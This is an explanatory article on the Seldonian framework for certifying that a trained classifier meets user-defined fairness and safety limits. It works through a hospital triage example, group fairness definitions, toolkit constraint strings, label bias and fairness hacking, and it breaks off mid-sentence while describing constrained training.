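# Verifying that a learned classifier is safe and fair: user-specified definitions and held-out tests

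## What the procedure does and what it promises

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, or chest X-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia. In machine learning, an algorithm finds the sorting rule instead of a person writing it. The algorithm takes past cases with their right answers, searches a large family of possible rules for one that reproduces those answers well, and returns that rule as a trained model. These models now influence who gets a loan and how long people spend in prison, so it matters how often they are wrong and for whom.

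One way to control a classifier's errors is to set a measurable limit on them before training, and to release a model only if it passes a statistical test of that limit on data not used to build it. The best-developed version of this idea is the Seldonian framework, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues described in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). A Seldonian algorithm returns either a model that passed the test or "No Solution Found" (NSF).

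### One run through the procedure

Suppose a hospital's emergency department wants a classifier for triage, the sorting of patients on arrival. The model should mark each patient "urgent" or "not urgent" based on the pulse, blood pressure, age and main complaint that a nurse enters. The hospital has 10,000 past records, half from each of two patient groups, A and B. Each record includes the doctors' later judgement of whether the patient had needed care at once, and in 3,000 of them the doctors judged that the patient had. Real projects also have to choose an outcome like this. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, for example, counts a triage patient as a bad case if the patient enters intensive care within 24 hours or dies during the visit. The 30% share in our example is realistic for a broad definition of urgency. In the Boston data that Lett, Shahbandegan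 and colleagues (2025) used in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, 29.5% of 160,016 emergency visits ended in hospital admission.

The classifier can mark a non-urgent patient "urgent", which is a false positive, or an urgent patient "not urgent", which is a false negative. Two groups can have similar rates of one mistake and different rates of the other. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* reports both for a pneumonia detector, tested on 250 pneumonia cases and 250 other cases of each sex. The detector missed 45 pneumonia cases among the men and 50 among the women, but it gave 55 false positives among the men and 73 among the women.

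The hospital starts by stating its definition. Its staff worry most about urgent patients left in the waiting room, and they will not accept a classifier that does this much more often to one group. So they use the false negative rate (FNR), the share of urgent patients whom the model marks "not urgent", and they allow a gap of at most 10 percentage points between the groups. Written as a constraint function, with θ standing for a trained model:

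g(θ) = |FNR_A(θ) − FNR_B(θ)| − 0.10

A model is acceptable when g is zero or less. The 0.10 is the tolerance, ε. *AI Safety*, an introduction from UMass Amherst, where most of the framework's inventors work, gives a constraint of the same form and size for male and female university applicants. The staff also pick a failure probability, δ, of 0.05, which is the largest chance they will accept that the whole procedure returns a model that breaks the constraint.

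The hospital next sets aside 2,000 records as safety data, drawing 1,000 at random from each group. These include 600 urgent cases, 300 from each group. The other 8,000 records are the candidate data. Because the draw is random, the sample differs from the hospital's patients at large only by chance. The designer chooses the proportions; in their regression algorithm, Thomas and colleagues kept 80% of the data for the test.

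Developers then train as many models as they like on the candidate data and choose one, called the candidate. They can use any method to choose it, provided that nobody touches the safety data. Choosing the most accurate model is a poor method because such a model often fails the test. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* instead chooses the best performer among the models that look likely to pass, based on the candidate data.

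In the safety test, suppose the candidate misses 24 of the 300 urgent patients in group A (8%) and 33 of the 300 in group B (11%), a gap of 3 percentage points. These 600 patients are only a sample, so the true gap, which the hospital would find if it could run the model on every patient of the kind its records describe, may be larger. The test therefore uses an upper confidence bound, a number computed from the sample by a method that, over many repeated samples, gives a result at or above the true value at least 95% of the time (for δ = 0.05). Here a standard approximation puts the bound on the gap at about 7.7 points. That is below the limit of 10, so the candidate passes and the hospital receives the model.

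With 24 and 45 misses instead, the observed gap would be 7 points, still inside the limit, but the bound would be about 12 points and the procedure would return NSF. The hospital would continue triage by nurses. It must not test its second-best model on the same 2,000 records. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) explains, for a procedure of the same design, that testing one model after another creates a multiple comparisons problem, in which a bad model eventually passes by luck.

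The hospital can't tell from an NSF result what went wrong. There may be too few records for the confidence it asked for, its definition may be impossible to meet, or the candidate may have been a bad one. NSF is still a useful answer to have. By contrast, ordinary least squares, the textbook way to fit a line to data, always returns a solution, however little data it is given, as UMass Amherst points out.

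This way of testing requires evidence that a model is safe or fair before accepting it, which is not how hospitals usually check for fairness. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, ran an alert system silently for 90 days in a children's intensive care unit and reported that it "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups", because no difference between groups was statistically significant. The system warned of 83% of critical events among white patients and 57% among Black patients. This 26-point gap did not reach significance (P = 0.07), a result that is more likely when data are scarce. The trial had only 99 events, and the paper lists low statistical power among its limitations. A Seldonian test with a 10-point tolerance would have returned NSF on those figures, because it requires evidence that the gap is within the tolerance, which is hard to show with so few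 events.

### Why a good average and a penalty are not enough

The usual check on a classifier is its accuracy on fresh records. Suppose another triage model gets 1,800 of 2,000 such records right, with the same make-up as the safety data. That is 90%, and suppose it is 90% in each group as well:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 300 | 300 |
| Missed (false negatives) | 15 | 75 |
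| Non-urgent patients | 700 | 700 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 85 | 25 |
| Total errors | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False negative rate | 5% | 25% |

The accuracy figures match exactly, but an urgent patient from group B is five times as likely to be left waiting. Accuracy combines false positives and false negatives, so it cannot show how many of each a group receives. Subtler scores can also miss such differences. Lett and colleagues trained models to predict emergency admissions, with and without a correction for false negatives in groups defined by both ethnicity and gender. In the Boston adult data, the correction lowered the average false negative rate across these groups from 14.2% to 12.5%. The overall AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks admitted patients above discharged ones, stayed at 0.85, so that score alone gave no reason to prefer either model.

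Thomas and colleagues built an example in which an algorithm produces unfair results even though neither group has too few records and the labels contain no prejudice. Job applicants come from two equally large groups, A and B, with aptitudes that average 1 in group A and −1 in group B. A résumé score x equals the true aptitude plus random noise, and the algorithm has to predict aptitude from x without seeing the group. The researchers drew 10,000 training sets of 1,000 applicants and fitted an ordinary least-squares line to each. They measured discrimination as the average prediction error in group A minus the average error in group B. The result was −0.67, on a scale where aptitudes mostly lie between −3 and 3.

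More data would not have helped. Even with unlimited data, the best straight line is ŷ = ⅔x. Group A's average score is 1, so the line predicts ⅔ on average where the truth is 1, an error of −⅓. For group B it predicts −⅔ where the truth is −1, an error of +⅓. The difference between the two errors is −⅔. The line minimises squared error by pulling predictions towards the middle, so its predictions are too low on average for the stronger group and too high for the weaker one.

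A developer who knows about the gap can add a penalty for it to the training objective. In the applicant example the algorithm would then maximise

−MSE(θ) − λ|d(θ)|

where MSE is the mean squared error, d is the discrimination measure just described, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. This does shrink the gap, and a penalty is a perfectly good way to produce candidates. It does not guarantee a limit, for two reasons.

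The first problem is that somebody has to pick λ. Bringing the average gap in the example down to 0.1 took a λ of about 4.9, and Thomas and colleagues could work that out only because they had invented the applicants and could generate as many training sets as they wanted. A hospital has only one set of records, so it can't find λ this way. A head nurse can say whether a 10-point gap in missed patients is tolerable, but wouldn't know what a λ of 4.9 means in practice.

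The other, more basic reason is that the algorithm computes the penalty on the same records it trains on, so a model may show no gap on those records and a wide one on next month's patients. No value of λ can fix this, because the difference comes from chance in which records were sampled. The procedure uses the safety data to detect it.

### The promise, term by term

What the framework promises is this:

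Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

- D is the entire data set, all 10,000 records and not a single patient. It counts as random because other patients might have come through the door. Any random numbers that the algorithm uses, for example to split the records, belong to D as well.
- a is the learning algorithm, which here means the whole procedure from the split to the safety test.
- a(D) is what comes out when the algorithm runs on D: a trained model or NSF.
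- g is the constraint function. By convention g(NSF) is zero or less, so declining to return a model never breaks the constraint.
- δ is the failure probability, 0.05 for the hospital.

Thomas and colleagues call the task of designing such an algorithm a Seldonian optimization problem. The goal is to find, among the algorithms under consideration, the one with the highest usefulness f(a), subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every constraint i. Ordinary machine learning searches for the best model rather than the best algorithm. The usefulness term is needed because an algorithm that always returns NSF satisfies every constraint. Designers don't expect to find the best algorithm, so one counts as Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints and is designed to do well on f. It is quasi-Seldonian if its bounds rest on an approximation, as the hospital's do. Each constraint has its own δ, so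 two constraints at 0.05 leave up to a 10% chance that the returned model breaks at least one of them.

In their supplement, Thomas and colleagues reject the more natural requirement that *this model* be safe with 95% probability. Once training is over, the model is fixed and its true gap is a particular number, perhaps 6 points or 13. The probability that it is safe is therefore either 0 or 1, and the requirement reduces to "return a safe model", which does not help someone who does not know which models are safe.

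A second attempt would choose the most accurate model from those that the data give 95% confidence are safe. This is worse, because it sounds right but can fail badly. Each unsafe model has a small chance of looking safe on a given data set, so an algorithm that searches through many models will find some that do. Thomas and colleagues show that the probability of choosing an unsafe model can be as large as δ times the number of models searched (or 1, if that is smaller). At δ = 0.05, this maximum reaches 1 with twenty models.

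The framework's probability guarantee applies to the algorithm. If the hospital collected 1,000 fresh sets of 10,000 records from the same population and ran the whole procedure on each, at most about 50 runs should return a model whose true gap is over 10 points. The hospital runs the procedure only once, so its confidence in the resulting model rests on how the procedure would perform across those hypothetical runs.

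The 5% is a share of all runs, including those that end in NSF. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 runs return NSF, 60 return a good model and 40 return a bad one. Only 4% of the runs went wrong, which is within the limit, but 40 of the 100 released models are bad. This can happen when training produces mostly bad candidates and a few of them pass the test. A hospital would therefore be wrong to read δ = 0.05 as "95% of the models that pass are fine", and it has good reason to care about the quality of its candidates even with a sound test at the end.

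The promise is also of little use where NSF is not an option, and Thomas and colleagues concede that their formulation may not be viable there. They have in mind cases where a way of deciding already exists, such as nurse triage here.

### Where the framework came from

This work began in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from the outcomes of past actions. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), let the user set a minimum level of performance and a probability δ, and kept the chance of returning a policy below that level at or below δ. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, an August 2017 preprint by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, introduced the general framework, which replaced performance with any measure of bad behaviour the user defines. The *Science* paper of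 November 2019 added a classification algorithm to the earlier ones. The name "Seldonian" comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who makes probabilistic predictions about society.

Both papers give the same reason for the change. In the standard approach, the user of an algorithm has to make it behave, either by finding the right λ or by listing in advance which models are acceptable. That user is often a doctor or a bank manager with no training in statistics. The framework moves this work to the designer, who has to build the test into the algorithm. The user defines bad behaviour and decides how often failure is tolerable. This division of labour seems sensible, but it still leaves the user with substantial work. A hospital, for example, has to supply records that resemble its future patients and choose a definition that captures the harms it wants to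 avoid.

A hospital that buys a finished classifier gets less from the procedure. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) objects that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but "cannot regulate an existing solution trained by some third-party algorithm". This is true, but the hospital could still run the safety test on the purchased model, since the test does not depend on where a candidate came from, as long as the vendor never had the safety data. The hospital would then learn whether to use the model but would have no way to repair it.

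The larger limit, which the inventors state in the opening paragraph of both papers, is that the framework does not address bad behaviour that the user never considered. The triage constraint, for example, only compares two groups, so a classifier that misses 40% of urgent patients in each group has a gap of zero and meets the hospital's definition.

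## Writing a fairness or safety definition that can be tested

To rule out a classifier that misses many urgent patients in both groups alike, the hospital's staff need a limit on the misses themselves.

Getting from a worry to a constraint function takes four decisions. The staff have to decide which patients they are worried about, which rate measures the harm, whether to hold that rate against a fixed number or against another group's rate, and how much harm they will tolerate. Here they are worried about urgent patients who sit unnoticed in the waiting room. The false negative rate measures that, and a fixed number suits the worry better than a comparison. Suppose they settle on 5%:

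g_miss(θ) = FNR(θ) − 0.05

The candidate that passed the earlier test would fail this miss limit, because it missed 57 of the 600 urgent patients, or 9.5%. The miss limit also makes the old constraint unnecessary. Both groups have the same number of urgent patients, so a model that misses 5% of them overall can miss at most 10% in one group and none in the other, and the gap can't exceed 10 points.

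The miss limit does not cover the 70% of patients who are not urgent. A model could meet it and still send many non-urgent patients from group A straight to a doctor while similar patients from group B wait. The staff therefore also limit the gap in referral rates, meaning the share of each group that the model marks "urgent". With PR for "positive rate", this referral limit is:

g_ref(θ) = |PR_A(θ) − PR_B(θ)| − 0.10

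A model that marks every patient urgent meets both limits, because it misses no urgent patients and refers 100% of each group. It is also wrong about 70% of patients. Constraints exclude some models but don't rank the rest, so the hospital depends on the training objective to avoid this one.

### Five ways to compare groups

Thomas and colleagues tried their classification algorithm on the records of 43,303 Brazilian university students. The algorithm had to predict from nine entrance-exam scores whether a student's grade average would reach 3.0, without treating men and women too differently. The researchers repeated the experiment with five definitions of "too differently", each with its own tolerance:

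| Definition | A model is acceptable when |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact | min(PR_A / PR_B, PR_B / PR_A) ≥ 0.80 |
| Demographic parity | abs(PR_A − PR_B) ≤ 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | abs(FNR_A − FNR_B) ≤ 0.20 |
| Predictive equality | abs(FPR_A − FPR_B) ≤ 0.20 |
| Equalized odds | abs(FNR_A − FNR_B) + abs(FPR_A − FPR_B) ≤ 0.35 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who get the positive decision among those who do not merit it. Moving all the terms in each line to one side gives a constraint function, g. For disparate impact, g is 0.80 minus the smaller ratio.

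**Disparate impact** protects whichever group receives the positive decision less often. It comes from the "80% rule", which a California advisory committee developed in 1971 for hiring: an employer that hires half of its male applicants must hire at least two fifths of its female applicants. Because the rule uses a ratio, even a small difference in rates can violate it when positive decisions are rare. For example, rates of 2% and 1% fail, even though rates of 90% and 75% pass.

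**Demographic parity** compares the same groups but subtracts their rates of positive decisions, so rates of 2% and 1% pass easily because they differ by only one percentage point. The hospital's referral limit uses this definition. Neither definition measures whether the right people get the positive decision. A triage model could refer the 300 sickest patients in group A and the 300 healthiest in group B, and both measures would show perfect equality.

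**Equal opportunity** protects people who merit the positive decision, such as urgent patients or capable students. The hospital's original constraint was an example. Equal opportunity doesn't cover false positives, and it depends on correct records of who merited the positive decision.

**Predictive equality** protects people who do not merit the positive decision. This matters less in triage, where a false positive means little more than a needless early examination. In criminal justice, the "positive" decision is usually a prediction that someone will reoffend, so a false positive can lead to bail being denied to someone who would not. Equal opportunity then concerns reoffenders whom the model marks as low-risk, an error that benefits them. It therefore helps to check which decision counts as positive before choosing a definition by its name.

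**Equalized odds** covers both false positives and false negatives. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E*, which repeats the 2019 experiment with newer software, defines it by adding the gaps between groups in the two error rates. A model with a 35-point gap in false negatives and none in false positives would pass, although it fails equal opportunity by a wide margin. So a definition that sounds stricter can be looser in practice, depending on its tolerance.

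All five definitions compare averages over groups, which leaves individuals unprotected. Brun, Thomas and Meliou, in *Engineering Software to Prevent Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, describe a test of a decision tree trained to equalise outcomes between men and women. Changing only the gender in each person's record flipped the tree's decision for more than 11% of people. Causal fairness, another definition, requires the same decision whichever gender the record shows.

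### Constraint strings and how to set the two numbers

The Seldonian Toolkit is a set of Python libraries with a browser interface, which Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit* (2023), built so that a domain expert could write constraints without programming the algorithm. The user writes each definition as a line of text called a constraint string. Theirs for demographic parity is:

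`abs((PR | [Male]) - (PR | [Female])) - 0.15 <= 0`

The vertical bar is a filter, so `PR | [Male]` means the positive rate among men. In the browser, the user can build this line by dragging blocks for rates, arithmetic signs, functions such as `abs` and `min`, and constants. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Interface GUI documentation*, there is also a button for each of the five definitions above, and the user can edit the result. The hospital's constraints would read:

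`abs((PR | [A]) - (PR | [B])) - 0.10 <= 0`

`FNR - 0.05 <= 0`

The miss limit has no filter because it applies to all urgent patients together.

The tolerance ε is the constant in the constraint string, and the user enters the failure probability δ in a separate box for each constraint. ε has no standard value. For demographic parity in the student experiment, Seldonian ML gives 0.2 and the original supplement gives 0.15, and Thomas and colleagues call their tolerances illustrative. A sensible way to choose ε is to convert it into a number of patients, so that a head nurse can judge whether it is acceptable. The miss limit allows up to 50 of every 1,000 urgent patients to go unrecognised, and the referral limit allows one group up to 100 more referrals than the other per 1,000 patients in each group.

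The amount of data also limits how small the tolerance can be. With 1,000 safety records from each group and referral rates near 30%, the upper confidence bound lies about 4 points above the observed gap. A tolerance of 3 points would therefore produce NSF even for a candidate that referred the same share of both groups in the sample.

δ should depend on how bad it would be to release a model that breaks the constraint. Hoag and colleagues give an example with δ = 0.001, or 99.9% confidence. For the hospital's referral limit, moving from 0.05 to 0.001 would widen the 4-point margin to almost 7, so a candidate would need an observed gap of about 3 points or less to pass. A low δ is therefore no substitute for a strict ε. A hospital could be 99.9% sure of meeting a limit that is far too generous.

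Some harms are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. Hoag and colleagues mention a chess robot that broke a child's finger. In such cases, a developer may have to use another trained model to score the harm.

### Fixed limits and comparisons with current practice

The staff could specify 5% because they had some idea of what good triage looks like. For many harms, nobody knows what number to specify, and a comparison with current practice is easier to state.

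Thomas and colleagues used one for insulin. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and a formula called a bolus calculator works out the dose. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to coma or death. The researchers scored each simulated day by how much low blood sugar occurred, with the heaviest penalties for dangerously low levels. They then required that a new dosing policy θ should do no worse on average than the present policy θ₀:

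g(θ) = E[harm under θ] − E[harm under θ₀]

E stands for the expected value, the average over all the days that might occur. The user doesn't need to know either average, only how to recognise a bad day. The score could be 1 if something bad happened and 0 if not. Then g compares the probability of a bad day under each policy.

The hospital could likewise require that the model miss no larger a share of urgent patients than its nurses do now. It would need the nurses' decisions for the same patients. This limit is attainable, since the nurses already meet it, while a fixed limit of 5% may be impossible for any model given only pulse, blood pressure, age and complaint.

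However, a relative limit accepts whatever harm already exists. If the nurses miss 20% of urgent patients, a model that misses 19% is acceptable. Small allowances can also add up. If each update may be at most one point worse than the present version, five updates could make triage five points worse. A hospital with enough data can avoid both problems by also setting a fixed limit.

### When equal referral rates are the wrong demand

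The referral limit is reasonable in our example because 30% of each group needs urgent care. If group A were older, 50% of its patients might need urgent care, compared with 30% in group B. A classifier that made no mistakes would then refer 50% of A and 30% of B, and this 20-point gap would exceed the limit by 10 points.

A model could pass only by making mistakes. With 1,000 patients in each group, reducing the gap from 20 points to 10 requires at least 100 wrong decisions, either urgent patients missed in A or non-urgent patients referred in B. The miss limit allows at most 40 misses among the 800 urgent patients, so at least 60 of the mistakes must be referrals of non-urgent patients in B. These patients gain little from an early examination and take doctors' time from people who need it.

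Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, similarly argues that equal rates suit hiring and university admissions, where an institution may want, or the law may require, equal proportions from each group. They are hard to justify for predicting who will commit another crime. Whether they suit medicine needs separate judgement, because patient populations and the consequences of errors differ between settings (*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, 2026).

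A hospital with good evidence that need differs between its groups should loosen or drop the referral limit. That evidence must be independent of the referral habits in question, because if doctors have been overlooking group B for years, the records will also show less need in that group.

### Definitions that cannot all hold

Northpointe's COMPAS software scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to be rated high-risk. Northpointe answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the data, and Chouldechova showed why with an equation:

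FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that really belongs in the positive class. PPV, or precision, is the share of positive decisions that are correct. The equation follows from counting. The table applies it to triage, with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
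| Urgent | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Urgent and referred | 400 | 240 |
| All referrals, at precision 0.8 | 500 | 300 |
| False alarms | 100 | 60 |
| Non-urgent | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |

The base rates, the precision and the miss rate together determine the false positive rates, which must be 20% and 8.6% whatever algorithm produced the model. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the precision and miss rate were the same for both groups, those base rates would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants.

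Tolerances can make the demands compatible again. In the triage table, a limit of 10 points on the gap in false positive rates cannot be met, but a limit of 11.5 points can. Alternatively, the hospital could keep the limit at 10 and let precision differ slightly between the groups. Ten more false alarms in group B would raise its false positive rate to 10% and lower its precision from 80% to 77.4%. Making both false positive rates exactly 20% would lower group B's precision much further, to 63%, because it would then have 140 false alarms.

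Better predictions also reduce the conflict. With a precision of 0.95 and a miss rate of 0.05, the two false positive rates would be 5% and 2.1%, a difference few hospitals would care about. With perfect predictions, both rates would be zero.

The referral limit can also conflict with equal error rates. If both groups have a miss rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 20%, the gap in referral rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by (1 − 0.2 − 0.2). For base rates of 50% and 30%, the gap in referral rates is 12 points, which exceeds the hospital's limit of 10 but is within the limit of 15 in the student experiment. People who call a combination of definitions "impossible" usually assume exact equality, but with tolerances as loose as those of 2019, a classifier can often satisfy several definitions at once.

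Some requirements conflict too much for any reasonable tolerance to reconcile them. In the job-applicant example, average aptitude differed by 2 between the groups, on a scale of roughly −3 to 3. A user might ask for both equal average predictions and equal average errors. But the difference in average predictions minus the difference in average errors always equals the true difference in average aptitude, so the two tolerances would have to add up to at least 2. Thomas and colleagues note that a Seldonian algorithm should return NSF with high probability for such a request. Because NSF doesn't include a reason, the hospital should do this arithmetic before training, using base rates from the candidate data.

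### Labels that measure the wrong thing

Every error rate compares the model's predictions with labels, the recorded "right answers". If the labels are wrong, the test measures the wrong thing and can pass a harmful model with high confidence.

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm used predicted health-care costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients have poorer access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally sick white patients, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

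A fairness test on the cost label would probably have missed the problem, because the predictions of cost were equally good for both groups (*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, 2025). The original evidence came from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre (*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 2026), so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The same problem can arise wherever a convenient record replaces the thing people care about.

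Triage has the same weakness. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients in each group were truly urgent, but the doctors recorded all 300 in group A and only 180 in group B. A model that reproduced the records perfectly would have a measured miss rate of zero in both groups, but it would actually miss 120 of group B's 300 urgent patients, or 40%. The referral limit can detect this problem when the miss limit can't, because it doesn't use the doctors' judgement. The model would refer 30% of group A and 18% of group B, a gap of 12 points. This is a good reason to include at least one constraint that doesn't depend on labels, provided the groups' true needs are similar.

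*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) suggests asking whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. To answer that, the hospital needs a second measure of need, such as the signs of uncontrolled illness that Obermeyer and colleagues used. The hospital could have independent doctors review a few hundred files without seeing the original judgement, then compare how often their judgements differ from the original ones in each group. Comparing several labels also helps, where they are available. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, starting from a sample of 1,024 patients balanced by race.

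### Groups that the data do not show

The toolkit needs a column in the data for every group that a constraint mentions, but the model doesn't have to use that column. In the student experiment, the models predicted from exam scores alone, and gender was used only in the constraints. Deleting group membership from the records would prevent the developer from testing those constraints, and it wouldn't make the model fair, since postal codes and names can contain much of the same information.

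The group entry is often missing for some patients. Suppose nurses rarely record the group of patients who arrive unconscious. If the hospital drops these records, it no longer tests the model on some of its sickest patients. It should keep them, so that these patients still count towards the miss limit, which applies whether or not a patient's group is recorded.

Coarse categories can hide unfairness that runs in opposite directions. Brun and colleagues imagine a lender that approves every "green" applicant and rejects every "purple" one in Europe, and does the reverse in Asia. If all four groups are the same size, the demographic parity difference between green and purple applicants is zero. They also cite an example by Michael Kearns and colleagues, in which a classifier gives the positive decision only to Black men and white women. If all four combinations of race and gender are equally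 common, half of each race and half of each gender get the positive decision, even though no Black women or white men do.

The toolkit can test such intersections. For example, `FPR | [female, race_white]` is the false positive rate among people who are both female and white. But each intersection contains fewer people than the groups it combines. If the hospital split each group by sex and three age bands, its 300 urgent patients per group would leave about 50 in each cell. Even if the model missed none of those 50, the test could not establish at 95% confidence that its miss rate was below 5%, because a model with a true miss rate of 5% would miss none of 50 patients about 8% of the time. With no misses, the cell would need at least 59 urgent patients.

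The hospital therefore has to choose which intersections matter most and perhaps collect more records for them. Leaving an attribute out is risky. In one of Brun and colleagues' tests, training a decision tree not to discriminate by gender made it discriminate by race 38.4% of the time.

### Who chooses the definition

Hoag and colleagues expect domain experts such as doctors and hiring managers to write the requirements, but the people affected by the decisions may want something different. *I think this is fair* (2025) studied how people without AI expertise choose which characteristics to protect, how to measure unfairness for each, and how much to tolerate. Participants picked different measures for different characteristics, and some wanted to satisfy two measures at once or combine parts of several into a new one. They tended to set strict tolerances, though these varied from person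 to person.

*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) reviews related work and reports that experts rely on comparisons between groups, partly because these are statistically feasible, while affected people put more weight on how a system treats individuals. Most earlier studies only let participants choose from existing fairness measures, although people often prefer to define their own.

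The toolkit could accommodate much of this, because a constraint string can hold a custom formula. The harder problems are that strict tolerances need more data and that Chouldechova's equation can make it impossible to satisfy several measures at once. When that happens, somebody still has to explain the conflict to the participants and help them decide what to give up.

United States law used to offer one definition of unfairness, disparate impact, but the federal government now enforces it less. A policy has a disparate impact when it is neutrally worded but harms one group disproportionately, even without intent. In December 2025 the Justice Department stopped enforcing this standard against recipients of federal funds under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (2026). Several other departments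 followed. The list in National Law Review's *SBA Drops Disparate Impact but Says Workforce Data Can Still Prove Intent*, from around the end of September 2026, does not include the Department of Health and Human Services, whose rules matter most to a hospital.

The federal retreat from disparate impact extends to lending and employment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its enforcement of equal-credit law in April 2026, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination*. In June, the Justice Department called liability based on effects alone unconstitutional in employment cases too, arguing that it can push employers to consider race in their decisions. By October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had submitted for White House review a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines,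 according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Mondaq's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* explains that employers can still face disparate-impact claims under federal employment law (Title VII) and under state and local laws. Statistics on unequal outcomes can also still serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. Developers therefore still have legal reasons to measure these gaps, but they shouldn't treat the 80% formula as a legal safe harbour. Thomas and colleagues warned in 2019 that the machine-learning definition of disparate impact does not always match the legal one.

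### Fixing the definition in advance

Because there are so many fairness definitions, a developer can test a classifier against all of them and publish only the results that look good. Meding and Hagendorff (2023) call this fairness hacking and distinguish two forms. The developer can keep one measure and search through attributes such as age, race and marital status, or keep one attribute and search through measures.

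They demonstrated both on a model that predicted patients' use of health care from an American medical survey with 134 yes-or-no attributes. For race, 4 of 12 measures indicated bias against white people and 8 indicated bias against Black people, so an engineer could support either claim by reporting only one measure. They also simulated two groups whose accuracies differed by 70 percentage points, and three measures, including demographic parity, still showed no bias.

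Searching through many attributes for gaps is a multiple-comparisons problem, and statisticians usually correct for it by widening the confidence intervals. This correction can help a developer who wants to find no difference. In the survey data, the racial gap in equal opportunity was 12.1 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After correction for all 134 attributes, the interval included zero, so a company could hide a significant gap by testing many irrelevant attributes alongside it. This doesn't work with a Seldonian test, because a wider interval raises the upper confidence bound and makes the model less likely to pass. The test does not stop a developer from quietly dropping the attributes that fail.

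Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing and justifying the attributes and the measure before the analysis and, in the longer run, registering the plan publicly. For the hospital, this means that before anyone opens the safety data, the staff write down the two constraint strings with their tolerances, both values of δ, the source of the "urgent" label, the groups, and how they will treat missing entries. They can still explore the 8,000 candidate records first, for example to learn whether their demands conflict.

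Registering a poor definition doesn't improve it. The health-cost algorithm could have passed a carefully registered test of its cost predictions. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company first tested its algorithm on private data and then registered only the definition it knew the algorithm would meet, especially when the algorithm is proprietary. And a hospital may discover a real flaw in its definition only after seeing the results. It should then correct the definition and test the corrected version on new safety data, because the old results influenced the change.

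## Training candidate classifiers

Once the definition is written down, the hospital's developers can start training models on the 8,000 candidate records. A weak candidate will probably fail the safety test, and the hospital can use its safety data only once, so it is worth training many different models and comparing them before choosing one to test.

### Simple ways to get different models

The fastest way is to move the decision threshold. Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 for each patient, then mark everyone above a threshold, often 0.5, as urgent. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches more urgent patients but also sends more non-urgent ones to a doctor. This requires no retraining, so developers can try a hundred thresholds in seconds.

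Developers can also adjust a finished classifier differently for each group. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) compared one such adjustment with their own method. The adjustment left gaps between groups that were statistically indistinguishable from zero on test data, though it sometimes produced more errors than their method. However, the software needs each patient's group when it makes a decision, and a triage nurse may not have recorded it.

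Developers can also use a penalty to produce candidates, for example by training one model for each of ten values of the weight λ. This is manageable for one or two constraints. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, point out that trial and error becomes ineffective even for a moderate number of requirements. For example, trying every combination of ten values for each of four penalty weights would require training 10,000 models.

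Developers usually try several types of model because it is hard to know in advance which will work best. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, has few adjustable numbers, so its error rates on new patients usually stay close to those on the training records. Decision trees and neural networks can capture more complicated patterns, such as a pulse that is alarming only at certain ages, but they can also fit chance patterns in the training records.

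Many training programs make random choices, such as the order in which they process the records. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, and changing it gives a different model from the same data.

### Constrained training

Instead of guessing a penalty weight, developers can let the training program find it. For the hospital's two limits, the program looks for the model θ that minimises

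err(θ) + λ_ref · g_ref(θ) + λ_miss · g_miss(θ)

where err is the error rate. This looks like an ordinary penalty, but here the two λs, called Lagrange multipliers, change during training. After each round, the program updates each of them:

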